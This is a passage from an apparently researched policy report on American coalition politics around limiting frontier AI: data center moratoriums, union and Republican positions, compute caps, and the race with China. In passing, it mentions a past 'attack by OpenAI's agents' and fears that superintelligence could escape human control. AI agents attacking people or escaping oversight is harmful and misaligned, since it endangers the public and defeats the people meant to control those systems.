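Other safety advocates want the law to require checks on models without limiting their size. Before the July attack by OpenAI's agents, TheZvi thought that forcing every lab to slow down would be premature. He wanted mandatory testing and transparency, with any company that failed the tests required to stop training frontier models until it passed. That is stricter than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, whose tests nobody can fail. It would not limit compute, though, since a company that passed could train a model of any size.

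In March, the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, which says governments should prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. But when Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to do that in September, the group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. In the statement Roll Call quotes, he doesn't specify what he found excessive, but possibilities include the bill's prison sentences and its pause on models above 10²⁵ operations. Earlier that month, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

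In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their letter implied that these laws were not enough, but it asked the companies to work together voluntarily.

| Demand | Who makes it | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|
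| Ban on superintelligence | The 2025 statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | None stated |
| International ceiling on training runs | MIRI's researchers, Miotti of ControlAI | 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Pause if all leading companies pause | Stop the AI Race, PauseAI's London march | No figure, and no legal force |
| Tools for slowing AI later | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | None |
| Mandatory tests, with a halt for companies that fail | TheZvi | None |

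### The quarrel over the construction moratorium

In March 2026 Sanders announced that he would propose a national halt to data center construction, partly because superintelligence might escape human control. Some safety advocates were delighted, and speakers at the San Francisco march said Sanders was on their side. Others thought he would hurt their cause.

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues against the proposal on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted much of the AI safety movement's debate. The post shares Sanders's fear of extinction but doubts that a construction halt would reduce the danger, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would spend their money on better research with the chips they had or on power supplies for when construction resumed. Even a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months.

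The post gives no calculation, but the estimate is plausible. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting all the rest would have more than doubled their supply. A doubling takes about nine months at growth of 2.5 times a year. They could not outbid everyone else for every chip, so the true figure is lower, though a freeze confined to America would also let them use foreign sites. A commenter on the post worried that when more compute arrived after a freeze, more dangerous systems might follow rapidly, before anyone knew how to handle them.

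Sanders published the bill after these objections were written. Its bans on upgrades and on most exports of AI hardware answer some of them. The export ban also weakens the complaint that an American halt would do nothing about China, although China could still make its own chips. The objection about large sites already running still stands.

The author's greater worry is that voters and politicians could come to see AI safety as left-wing environmentalism, which would hurt every later proposal to govern compute. Much of the opposition to data centers rests on claims about water that the author thinks are wrong, and Sanders is on the left. The author would rather build a nonpartisan movement and aim for a treaty against superintelligence, with international monitoring of data center compute.

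So far, voters have not divided the way this argument assumes. Judging by the Heatmap and CNBC polls, support for a pause on advanced AI is more partisan than support for a construction halt. The fear behind this argument fits politicians better, as the White House's reaction to Hochul's pause in New York showed.

A second critique, Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, accepts that Sanders's concern about AI safety is real but argues that his moratorium is poor safety policy. In an exchange Asterisk published, one reader objected that the article had missed the strongest version of the proposal, since the bill opens with warnings about extinction. The author replied that Sanders's public statement led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs, and called the difference revealing. The LessWrong post, by contrast, credits Sanders with focusing on the right things in his video announcement.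 Sanders evidently presents the halt differently to different audiences, which helps him hold a broad coalition together but leaves each part of it unsure what he would trade away.

Defenders of the moratorium mostly don't claim it is good safety policy. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, another LessWrong post, argues that "bits and pieces" of a moratorium are tolerable if they strengthen the opposition to AI and give safety advocates a stake in it. It says many people already hate data centers, and safety advocates would do better to join them than to praise data centers while trying to win their support for technical regulation.

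The other defence is that a halt gives leverage, because companies that could not build would have a reason to accept safety legislation. Understanding AI suggests that the bill could also rally child welfare and labour groups. Even the threat of a halt might help. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the White House was taking a risk by relying on such limited rules. "Plan B is Bernie at the moment", he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The LessWrong critic concedes something similar, describing a best case in which the bill makes the idea of a pause respectable in Washington and then fails.

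The leverage is real, but it may win the wrong concession. That same month, the administration brought technology executives to Washington to promise to pay for their data centers' electricity. Such a promise addresses the most common complaints about electricity bills but does nothing about superintelligence. Safety advocates who support the halt therefore need partners who would hold out for a training law even after companies resolved the electricity issue. Few of the residents who fight data centers have shown signs of wanting such a law.

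### Extinction warnings and the left

Most of the movement's potential allies in Congress are on the left, where extinction warnings also meet the most suspicion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a view that such warnings are another form of hype for the industry, since claiming a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. People who hold this view want politicians to focus on what AI is already doing.

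Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about workers and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He said many people in the labour movement see AI as the latest kind of automation and surveillance, which employers already use to replace tasks and worsen conditions.

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is improving. Safety advocates want limits because they expect it to improve very quickly. People who think the companies are exaggerating see no need for a law against superintelligence, and may see the bill as free advertising for the companies. They could still support a construction halt, which saves power and land whatever AI turns out to do. A ceiling on training would offer them much less, because the models that employers use today would stay on sale.

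PauseAI's British branch organised a march in London in February with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group, and said that more than 300 people came. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended and thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". He accepted that groups with deep disagreements should be able to work together on a shared aim, but he felt that the other side was not cooperating. He heard mostly general hostility to big technology companies, a message he didn't want to support.

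Hazelden is one marcher and Merchant one observer, so their accounts don't show how common these feelings are. Labor groups and safety advocates have still cooperated at times. SAG-AFTRA endorsed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, which covers workers' concerns as well as the ban on superintelligence. But safety advocates and Sanders's allies have also backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries.

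### Influence without numbers

Safety advocates can get scientists in front of senators. Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for September 16, at which Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra were to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Safety advocates have also done the technical drafting a compute law would need on thresholds, chip tracking and verification, in more detail than any other group in the coalition.

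Advocates also have some money. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) began an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article in the AI news site Transformer, discloses that the institute also gives money to the site's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The center pays for the Understanding AI reporter who covered the March protest, though he says that it has no influence over his articles. Some of the best reporting on the movement therefore comes from people whose funding is linked to it.

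The institute's Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on September 15, showed their reach across parties. Nearly 300 people filled a hotel ballroom to hear Sanders and then Bannon, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Both attacked the industry's leaders, but they proposed different policies. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers," wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American labs and, according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026), to cut China off from American chips before turning to regulation at home.

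Bannon wants to limit only China's compute, which would make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate. He also has no vote in Congress. The American officials among the best-known signatories of the 2025 statement, such as Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, have left office. Among Republicans now in office, House Speaker Mike Johnson had just rejected a moratorium because of China, and Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" the day before the assembly. The visible gain in Congress came from the left, when Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

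The movement's weakness is its small size. About 200 people joined the San Francisco march, and slightly more than 300 joined the one in London, a city of some nine million. By comparison, hundreds attended a single planning meeting in Howell Township, which has about 8,000 residents. The superintelligence statement has 134,000 signatures, but signing takes far less effort than attending a march or a meeting, so the total is weak evidence of how many people would work for a law or change their vote over one.

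Trazzi has responded by recruiting more widely. For a later event, which he called The AI Protest, he invited speakers from other parts of the coalition and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's description of the participants as about half safety people and half "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought it had to work this way. By that estimate, a training limit would not address the main grievance of about half the participants.

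## Unions and the populist right

Safety advocates are few, so a binding limit would need partners with members and votes. Unions and the populist right have both, and they distrust AI companies. In 2025 the two groups helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. They have not yet found a law they both want to pass, and construction unions now openly side with the industry on data centers.

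### Electricians, plumbers and the case against a halt

In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress for "strong labor standards" on data center projects and against any ban on building them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. In IBEW's *Essential to the Future of AI* (2026), a union official says that the union had never received so many responses from Capitol Hill.

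Local 26, the IBEW's Washington-area branch, shows why the union cares about data centers. *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*, the branch's op-ed in the Iola Register, says its members worked about 14 million hours a year a decade ago and 28 million in 2025. Close to half of the current work is at data centers, according to Hsu (2026), *Union electricians welcome data center boom*. The rest comes to about 14 million hours, the same as ten years ago, so data centers probably account for nearly all of the growth. A fourth-year apprentice Hsu interviewed earned $43 an hour and had just gone up to 60 hours a week.

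Most of the data centers that Local 26 has built serve cloud storage, banking and streaming. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez halt might spare some similar sites that do not run AI at scale and whose hardware stays under the bill's limits. But the branch's next big project, a $100 billion investment in southern Virginia, is for AI.

Data centers matter more to construction workers in some places than in others. They made up 2.3% of American construction spending by the middle of 2026, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), but a union official in Columbus, Ohio, told the Associated Press that they took at least 40% of his members' hours (*In the PR battle for AI data centers*, 2026). The plumbers' union, the United Association (UA), says it has members on more than 90% of American data center projects, while a contractors' survey suggests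 that only about a third of the labor is union. These figures could both be right, because the UA's figure includes any project with even one crew of its members.

Mark McManus, the UA's president, defended his union's position to AP by saying that if it chose a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a good argument against a boycott by one union, since non-union contractors would take the work, but not against a federal halt, which would stop every contractor. His other reason, that the union has a larger share of this market than of most others, applies to both.

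The building trades also have less need for what Sanders is offering. His construction bill promises project labour agreements and prevailing wages once the halt ends. In April 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the umbrella body for the construction unions, signed a labour agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a data center campus in Michigan, a month after announcing partnerships with OpenAI, BlackRock and Meta. About 700 union tradespeople were soon working on that campus, the one Saline residents failed to stop. A union with such an agreement that backed the halt would give up work now for terms it already has. The offer is more useful on other companies' sites, and Ginny Hogan writes in Jacobin that Meta has tried to avoid union labour.

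Local 26 argues in its op-ed that the debate should be about rules and who enforces them, not whether to build. But in state capitals, unions have fought rules as well as bans. AP reports that they lobbied against Maine's moratorium, an Illinois proposal that data centers supply their own energy, and ending a sales tax exemption in Virginia. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told AP that she struggled to win her own party's support for a data center bill because the unions backed one she considers weaker. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) found labor groups resisting cost restrictions and water standards from California to New Jersey.

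Some state proposals come closer to the IBEW's demand. Bills introduced in Michigan would require data centers to run apprenticeships, pay prevailing wages and use project labour agreements to qualify for special electricity rates, according to MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates*. Minnesota and Washington considered tying tax breaks to prevailing wages. A senator who wants unions to tolerate a ratepayer protection bill would probably have to add terms like these.

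In September, five construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and Blackstone's data center company QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols 2026). The five are the IBEW, the UA, the iron workers, the insulators and the sheet metal workers (SMART). The alliance wants to agree standards with state and local officials in 2027 to prevent moratoriums, starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Nichols does not list the Laborers' union (LIUNA), another NABTU member, but this may mean only that it had not been recruited.

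The alliance's Ohio poll found that 67% of people had an unfavourable opinion of data centers and 18% had a favourable one. The alliance says those numbers flip when data centers promise low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. ARI's poll had a similar finding about conditions, but the alliance has more reason to want this result, and voters who like a promise in a survey may not believe it when a developer makes it.

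Unions have so far influenced politicians more than residents. AP found that union representatives were sometimes the only people at a packed meeting to speak in favor of a project, and in Joliet, Illinois, a resident accused them of bullying people on the way in. Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, told Hsu that opposition was "a fever that's caught hold" on the left and the right. Townhall's *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America's Future* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that the UA's Local 602, which covers Virginia, Maryland and Washington, warned candidates who oppose new data centers not to expect its endorsement. In Kansas, a union of heating and railroad workers endorsed the Republican candidate for governor, Ty Masterson, mainly because his Democratic opponent opposed data center development.

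### Nurses, actors and drivers

The expectation that construction unions would fight a halt is well supported. It is less clear that other unions favor one. They worry about jobs, but few have backed a halt for that reason, let alone a ceiling on training.

Among unions, National Nurses United has come closest to supporting compute limits in its position on data centers. At a press conference that Sanders held in April, the union's speaker called their spread "a public health crisis, an environmental crisis, and a workers’ rights crisis", according to Bloomberg Law. On AI itself, the closest is the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which endorsed both California's SB 1047 and the Pro-Human declaration, but neither text would limit how much compute a developer may use.

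The Teamsters backed bills, passed by California's legislature in 2023 and 2024, that would have required a human in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed both. Union activists have also helped slow the arrival of autonomous cars in Boston, according to Understanding AI. But the Teamsters belong to North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) because they represent drivers who haul to building sites, and some of those drivers would lose work if construction halted.

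The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The IBEW, SAG-AFTRA and National Nurses United are all members. The federation would be campaigning against its own electricians if it endorsed a halt, and against its nurses if it opposed one. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that if someone asked the head of the AFL-CIO what should happen with AI policy, "I don’t think there would be a clear answer". The federation's Tech Institute endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, but signing a statement of principles is much less risky for an institute than backing a bill would be for the federation.

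Some on the labour left want the unions to choose a side. A week after the election, Stephen Lerner, the organiser behind the Justice for Janitors campaign, published *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026). His appeal suggests that little of the movement had joined by then. Hogan proposes a less painful route in Jacobin. She argues that public anger at AI puts the construction unions in a strong position to demand concessions from AI companies, such as safety measures, job protection and a share of profits. The unions would have to be willing to stop work, or at least to stop lobbying, if the companies refused, and nothing in the alliance with OpenAI suggests they are.

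### Why unions bargain over AI

American labour law gives a union far more power over its members' employer than over the company that makes the employer's software. Once a union represents a workforce, the employer has to negotiate with it over pay, hours and working conditions, and the members can strike if the talks fail. A screenwriters' union can therefore shut down a studio, but not an AI company's training run.

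The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are the best-known use of this power. The Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA for 118, over pay, residuals and AI. According to Understanding AI, the unions won terms that bar studios from using generative AI to replace writers or making writers rework AI-generated scripts, which generally pays less than original writing. The terms let writers use AI themselves if the company agrees. They also require studios to get actors' consent before making digital replicas of them, and to pay them for any replicas made.

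A cap on training compute would not have helped secure those terms. A studio can scan a face or draft a script with a model trained with far less compute than any ceiling Koopmanschap and Barten found, and every existing model would stay on sale. The contract also took effect within months and lets writers file a grievance if their studio breaks it, which no bill in Congress offers.

Contracts protect only the workers they cover, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. A studio bound by the writers' contract may also lose business to a company that is not. Merchant thinks the movement's problem is turning worry about AI into a campaign with "clearly defined goals and win conditions". A compute ceiling is at least a clearly defined goal. But a union would have reason to want one only if it expected future models to do its members' jobs so well that no contract clause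 could protect them. Many on the labour left, according to Merchant, instead see AI as more of the automation and surveillance they already know.

Like the writers, the construction unions bargain with whoever pays their members, which for construction workers is increasingly the AI industry.

### A pact without a moratorium

Union influence was visible in what Democrats left out of a campaign pledge in August 2026. By then, more than 15 candidates had signed the pledge, called the AI Pact. Organisers from the Political Integrity Project, a group opposed to money in politics, had written its five promises after talking to AI safety groups and others. Dan Osborn, an independent and former strike leader running for the Senate in Nebraska, was the only signer who was not a Democrat.

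The signers promised to support mandatory safety reviews for AI models, an AI dividend for workers, and the right of consumers and companies to sue over harm that a model causes. They also promised to oppose tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centers, but did not promise a construction moratorium. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, said the wording was deliberately measured because the pact was meant as a minimum that candidates with strong ties to labour could also accept.

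Majorities in both parties supported a halt in Heatmap's poll that summer. The organisers dropped it anyway, which suggests they gave the unions considerable weight, though it does not show that any particular union had asked them to. Osborn credited data centers with bringing infrastructure and jobs, but he was campaigning among farmers who feared losing land to them, and he thought a time-out didn't sound like a horrible idea.

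Signers were still free to go further. One of them, Will Lawrence of Michigan, was among the members-elect who joined Food & Water Watch in November to urge Congress to pass the federal halt. Another, Gina Hinojosa, won the governorship of Texas and will take over the pause on grid connections that her opponent, Greg Abbott, began. During the campaign, she attacked the pause for protecting people too little.

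The pact shows where candidates expect agreement on AI itself. People who wanted to regulate the industry and had consulted safety groups settled on model reviews and lawsuits over models. A developer could comply with all the pact's promises about models and still train a model of any size.

### How the Republican split opened

Republicans first fought each other openly over AI in the summer of 2025. The House had passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill but later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

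Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the two camps. The technology wing includes Elon Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. The nationalist populists include Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Hawley was among the first senators to attack the clause. Cruz tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, but the deal fell apart after Bannon and others complained angrily to her office. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

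Union leaders and left-wing Democrats such as Sanders also opposed the clause, so the blocking coalition spanned the political spectrum. On the Republican side, Greene called the clause a violation of states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but could not give up their powers to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a child protection law that her state had just passed, and told Woolf that she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly. Someone who opposed the clause because they wanted to leave the matter to the states might well vote against a federal department with the power to license training runs.

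Religious objections concern what AI is for. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the crux for the right is "man's place in the cosmos", the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers trying to build something greater than the human mind one of the most blasphemous things a person could attempt. That view could support a permanent ban on superintelligence more firmly than any estimate of risk, since better safety tests would not answer it. But a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

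### Humans First and mandatory testing

Humans First has tried harder than any other group to organise this part of the right around AI. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure. Axios reports that the group describes itself as a conservative grassroots organisation for an "America First AI policy". It has campaigned on AI models and on data centers, with a different demand for each.

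Humans First and its allies wrote to Trump asking for an executive order that would require the most capable AI systems to pass safety tests before release, with government audits like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*. The signatories said they did not trust companies to police themselves. If the tests worked like aircraft certification, a model that failed them would stay off the market, which would be stricter than the Hawley-Blumenthal programme. The order would still regulate release rather than training.

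The letter's four best-known signatories are Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Steinhauser and Van Beek belong to organisations that already worked on AI safety, so the letter is weaker evidence of a spontaneous movement among Trump's voters than it first appears. The administration still rejects mandatory licensing despite the letter.

Humans First has organised protests over data centers. Its spokesman Chris Barron, a Trump surrogate in 2016, told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand". When critics called the group a front for the left, he answered that Trump's movement had always worked by winning converts. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". That may be a hostile account, but Trump has kept praising data centers, and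 there is little evidence that he listens to the group.

Republican candidates have been quicker to take up the cause. Ken Paxton, running for the Senate in Texas, released a plan in August to make data centers legally liable for chatbots that harm children, combining two grievances that most politicians treat separately. Chuck Gray won a House primary in Wyoming the same month after advertisements that promised to "stop data centers" and called for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

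### Hawley's moratorium

Hawley is the most important Republican here because he has a vote in the Senate and his position has moved furthest. In October 2025 he accepted data center construction in Missouri as long as the data centers paid for their electricity, saying, "If data centers are going to come into the state, fine" (KBIA's *As more data centers come to Missouri* (2025)). Even that position put him at odds with Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe, and Representative Jason Smith, who wanted the investment.

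In February 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own source of power, to keep their costs off household bills. When Sanders proposed his halt in March, Hawley did not support it but said it got at "the real concern people have". In September he introduced a bill against tax breaks for data centers in low-income areas. Then, on November 11, eight days after Republicans lost both chambers, he posted a list on X of what Senate Republicans should do in their last six weeks in control. It included defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and a "MORATORIUM on data centers". Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, noted that no other Republican senator had called for one.

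Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) treats Hawley's call as a reaction to Republican losses. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a hostile piece from a conservative site, calls his reasons unclear but suggests he may be trying to repair the party's image. It argues that politicians who failed to modernise the grid are now blaming a new industry for the price of power, and that a party of growth should defend unpopular investment. The timing looks opportunistic, but Hawley had been pressing the electricity issue for a year before the election, so the proposed moratorium was a bigger version of an old demand.

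Hawley's halt would end much sooner than Sanders's. A spokesperson said it would last until Congress passed a bill of rights guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases, according to the report reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. The Sanders bill has many more conditions, and Republicans have already come close to meeting Hawley's only one. Newsweek reports that Democrats blocked a ratepayer bill from Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, which Trump said he would have signed. If Congress passed a similar bill soon after a Hawley halt began, builders would lose a few months and could then continue much as before, because paying for power adds little to the cost of a chip.

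Newsweek looked for allies and found few who share Hawley's goal. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire", but a local halt would not prevent building in the next county. Husted wanted developers to pay. Blumenthal has not called for a national halt. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, backs a statewide halt that would exempt projects that do not raise bills, pollute or involve secrecy agreements. Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed by Newsweek, distinguished between "a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally".

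Hawley's best partners for an actual halt are Democrats. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium and would normally become its chairman in January. Democrats were more cautious in late 2025, when Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a halt. Most Democrats asked about the idea then rejected it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

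In Kansas, these positions fit the parties badly. Republican Senator Marshall sympathises with residents who want to stop data centers, while a union there crossed over to back a Republican for governor so that builders could keep working.

### How many want a cap on training

None of these unions or Republicans appears to have asked for a ceiling on training compute. Two have backed a ban on superintelligence, SAG-AFTRA through the Pro-Human declaration and Bannon through the 2025 statement. A dash in the table means the actor has made no prominent demand on that subject.

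| Actor | Construction halt | Testing or liability | Power costs | Limit on AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBEW and allied trades | Oppose | – | Oppose some cost rules | – |
| National Nurses United | Condemns the boom | – | – | – |
| SAG-AFTRA | – | Backed SB 1047 | – | Superintelligence ban, no figure |
| AI Pact signers | Left out of the pact | Safety reviews, right to sue | Against tax breaks and excessive energy use | – |
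| Bannon | – | Tests before release | – | Superintelligence ban, no figure |
| Humans First | Protests against data centers | Tests before release | – | – |
| Marshall | Supports local halts | – | Criticises demand and tax breaks | – |
| Hawley | National, until rates are protected | Federal testing programme | Data centers supply their own power | – |

Hawley has come closest to supporting a cap on compute, since his bill with Blumenthal includes a compute threshold, though not a cap. He has also asked at a hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue", and said at an Axios summit that child safety was the most immediate issue. He could support a good deal of regulation without ever supporting a cap.

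A sponsor who replaced the construction halt with a training ceiling would face less union opposition. Electricians could keep building, and a contract clause about digital replicas would keep its value. The building trades might not support such a ceiling, particularly with OpenAI as a partner, but they would have less reason to threaten a senator over it. The populist right would be harder to keep in the coalition, because the polls suggest that its voters prefer a construction halt to a pause on AI.

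## National-security hawks and the race with China

Members of both parties would object that a bill capping training compute would help China win the AI race. National-security hawks argue that the country that leads in AI will have the most military and economic power, and that compute decides which country leads. They conclude that a cap on American compute would give China the lead, because an American law cannot stop Chinese developers from training larger models.

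President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

Others have cited the race with China to oppose particular measures. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium on data centers would wave a "surrender flag" to China. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to halt construction, Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Burgum. "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China," he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "A moratorium is China First."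 In July, after a Chinese model topped a coding leaderboard, David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and blamed blocked data centers, state regulation and proposals to approve models in advance, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

These remarks were about building and regulation, but the argument is stronger against a ceiling on training compute, which would immediately stop the largest new models.

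### What a lead is worth

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Tests from July give him some support. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, the model that had alarmed Sacks, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it that month. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

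A lead in hacking ability matters, but it doesn't let one country win the AI race for good. If Chinese developers match American models some months later, the leader has only those months to turn its advantage into weapons or economic growth. Trump's claim makes most sense if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that the follower can never catch up. Safety advocates expect developers to lose control in that same scenario. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that companies should not be free to build more advanced AI when their own leaders admit that control is slipping away. He and Trump both expect AI to be enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether the country that built it would control it.

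### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, reached a similar figure by a different method. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. It used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. It reported ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving any given task were more than ten times higher.

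The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the choice of tests. On three public mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 was no more than three points behind. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The unpublished test is better evidence, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says that DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a lag of three to six months, and that the gap may be widening as American firms use AI to build newer models.

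Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, says the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). That figure may not contradict the others, because it measures a difference in score, and a small difference in score can represent many months of work.

The hawks are right that the lead is short. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, China would probably be ahead before the year ended. But Chinese developers might not keep up that pace if they rely on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and which the hawks also want measures against. A pause in American development would then slow Chinese developers too, though nobody knows by how much.

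Having more compute doesn't always put a company ahead. Anthropic had the leading model in March, although Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 40% more compute than Anthropic the previous December. A country cut off from the best chips is probably at a much larger disadvantage than a company with less compute than its rival.

### What chips China can get

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If each were about as fast as an H100, they would provide roughly half the compute that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using in December 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it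 has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

China has other ways to get Nvidia's chips. On December 1 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of them had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

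Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule of November 16 requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A data center that already has the chips may also need a licence if it starts using them to supply a Chinese company with significant computing power, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

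China also makes its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a 2026 Townhall op-ed by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls. The count doesn't measure how powerful the chips were. Bessent says the Chinese are probably "many years behind" in building their own chips and have ordered few H200s.

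The hawks are right that an American training cap would not bind China, but American export policy already limits how much compute Chinese developers can get. The strictness of that limit has depended on the president's bargaining.

### Hawks who want to build and hawks who want to deny

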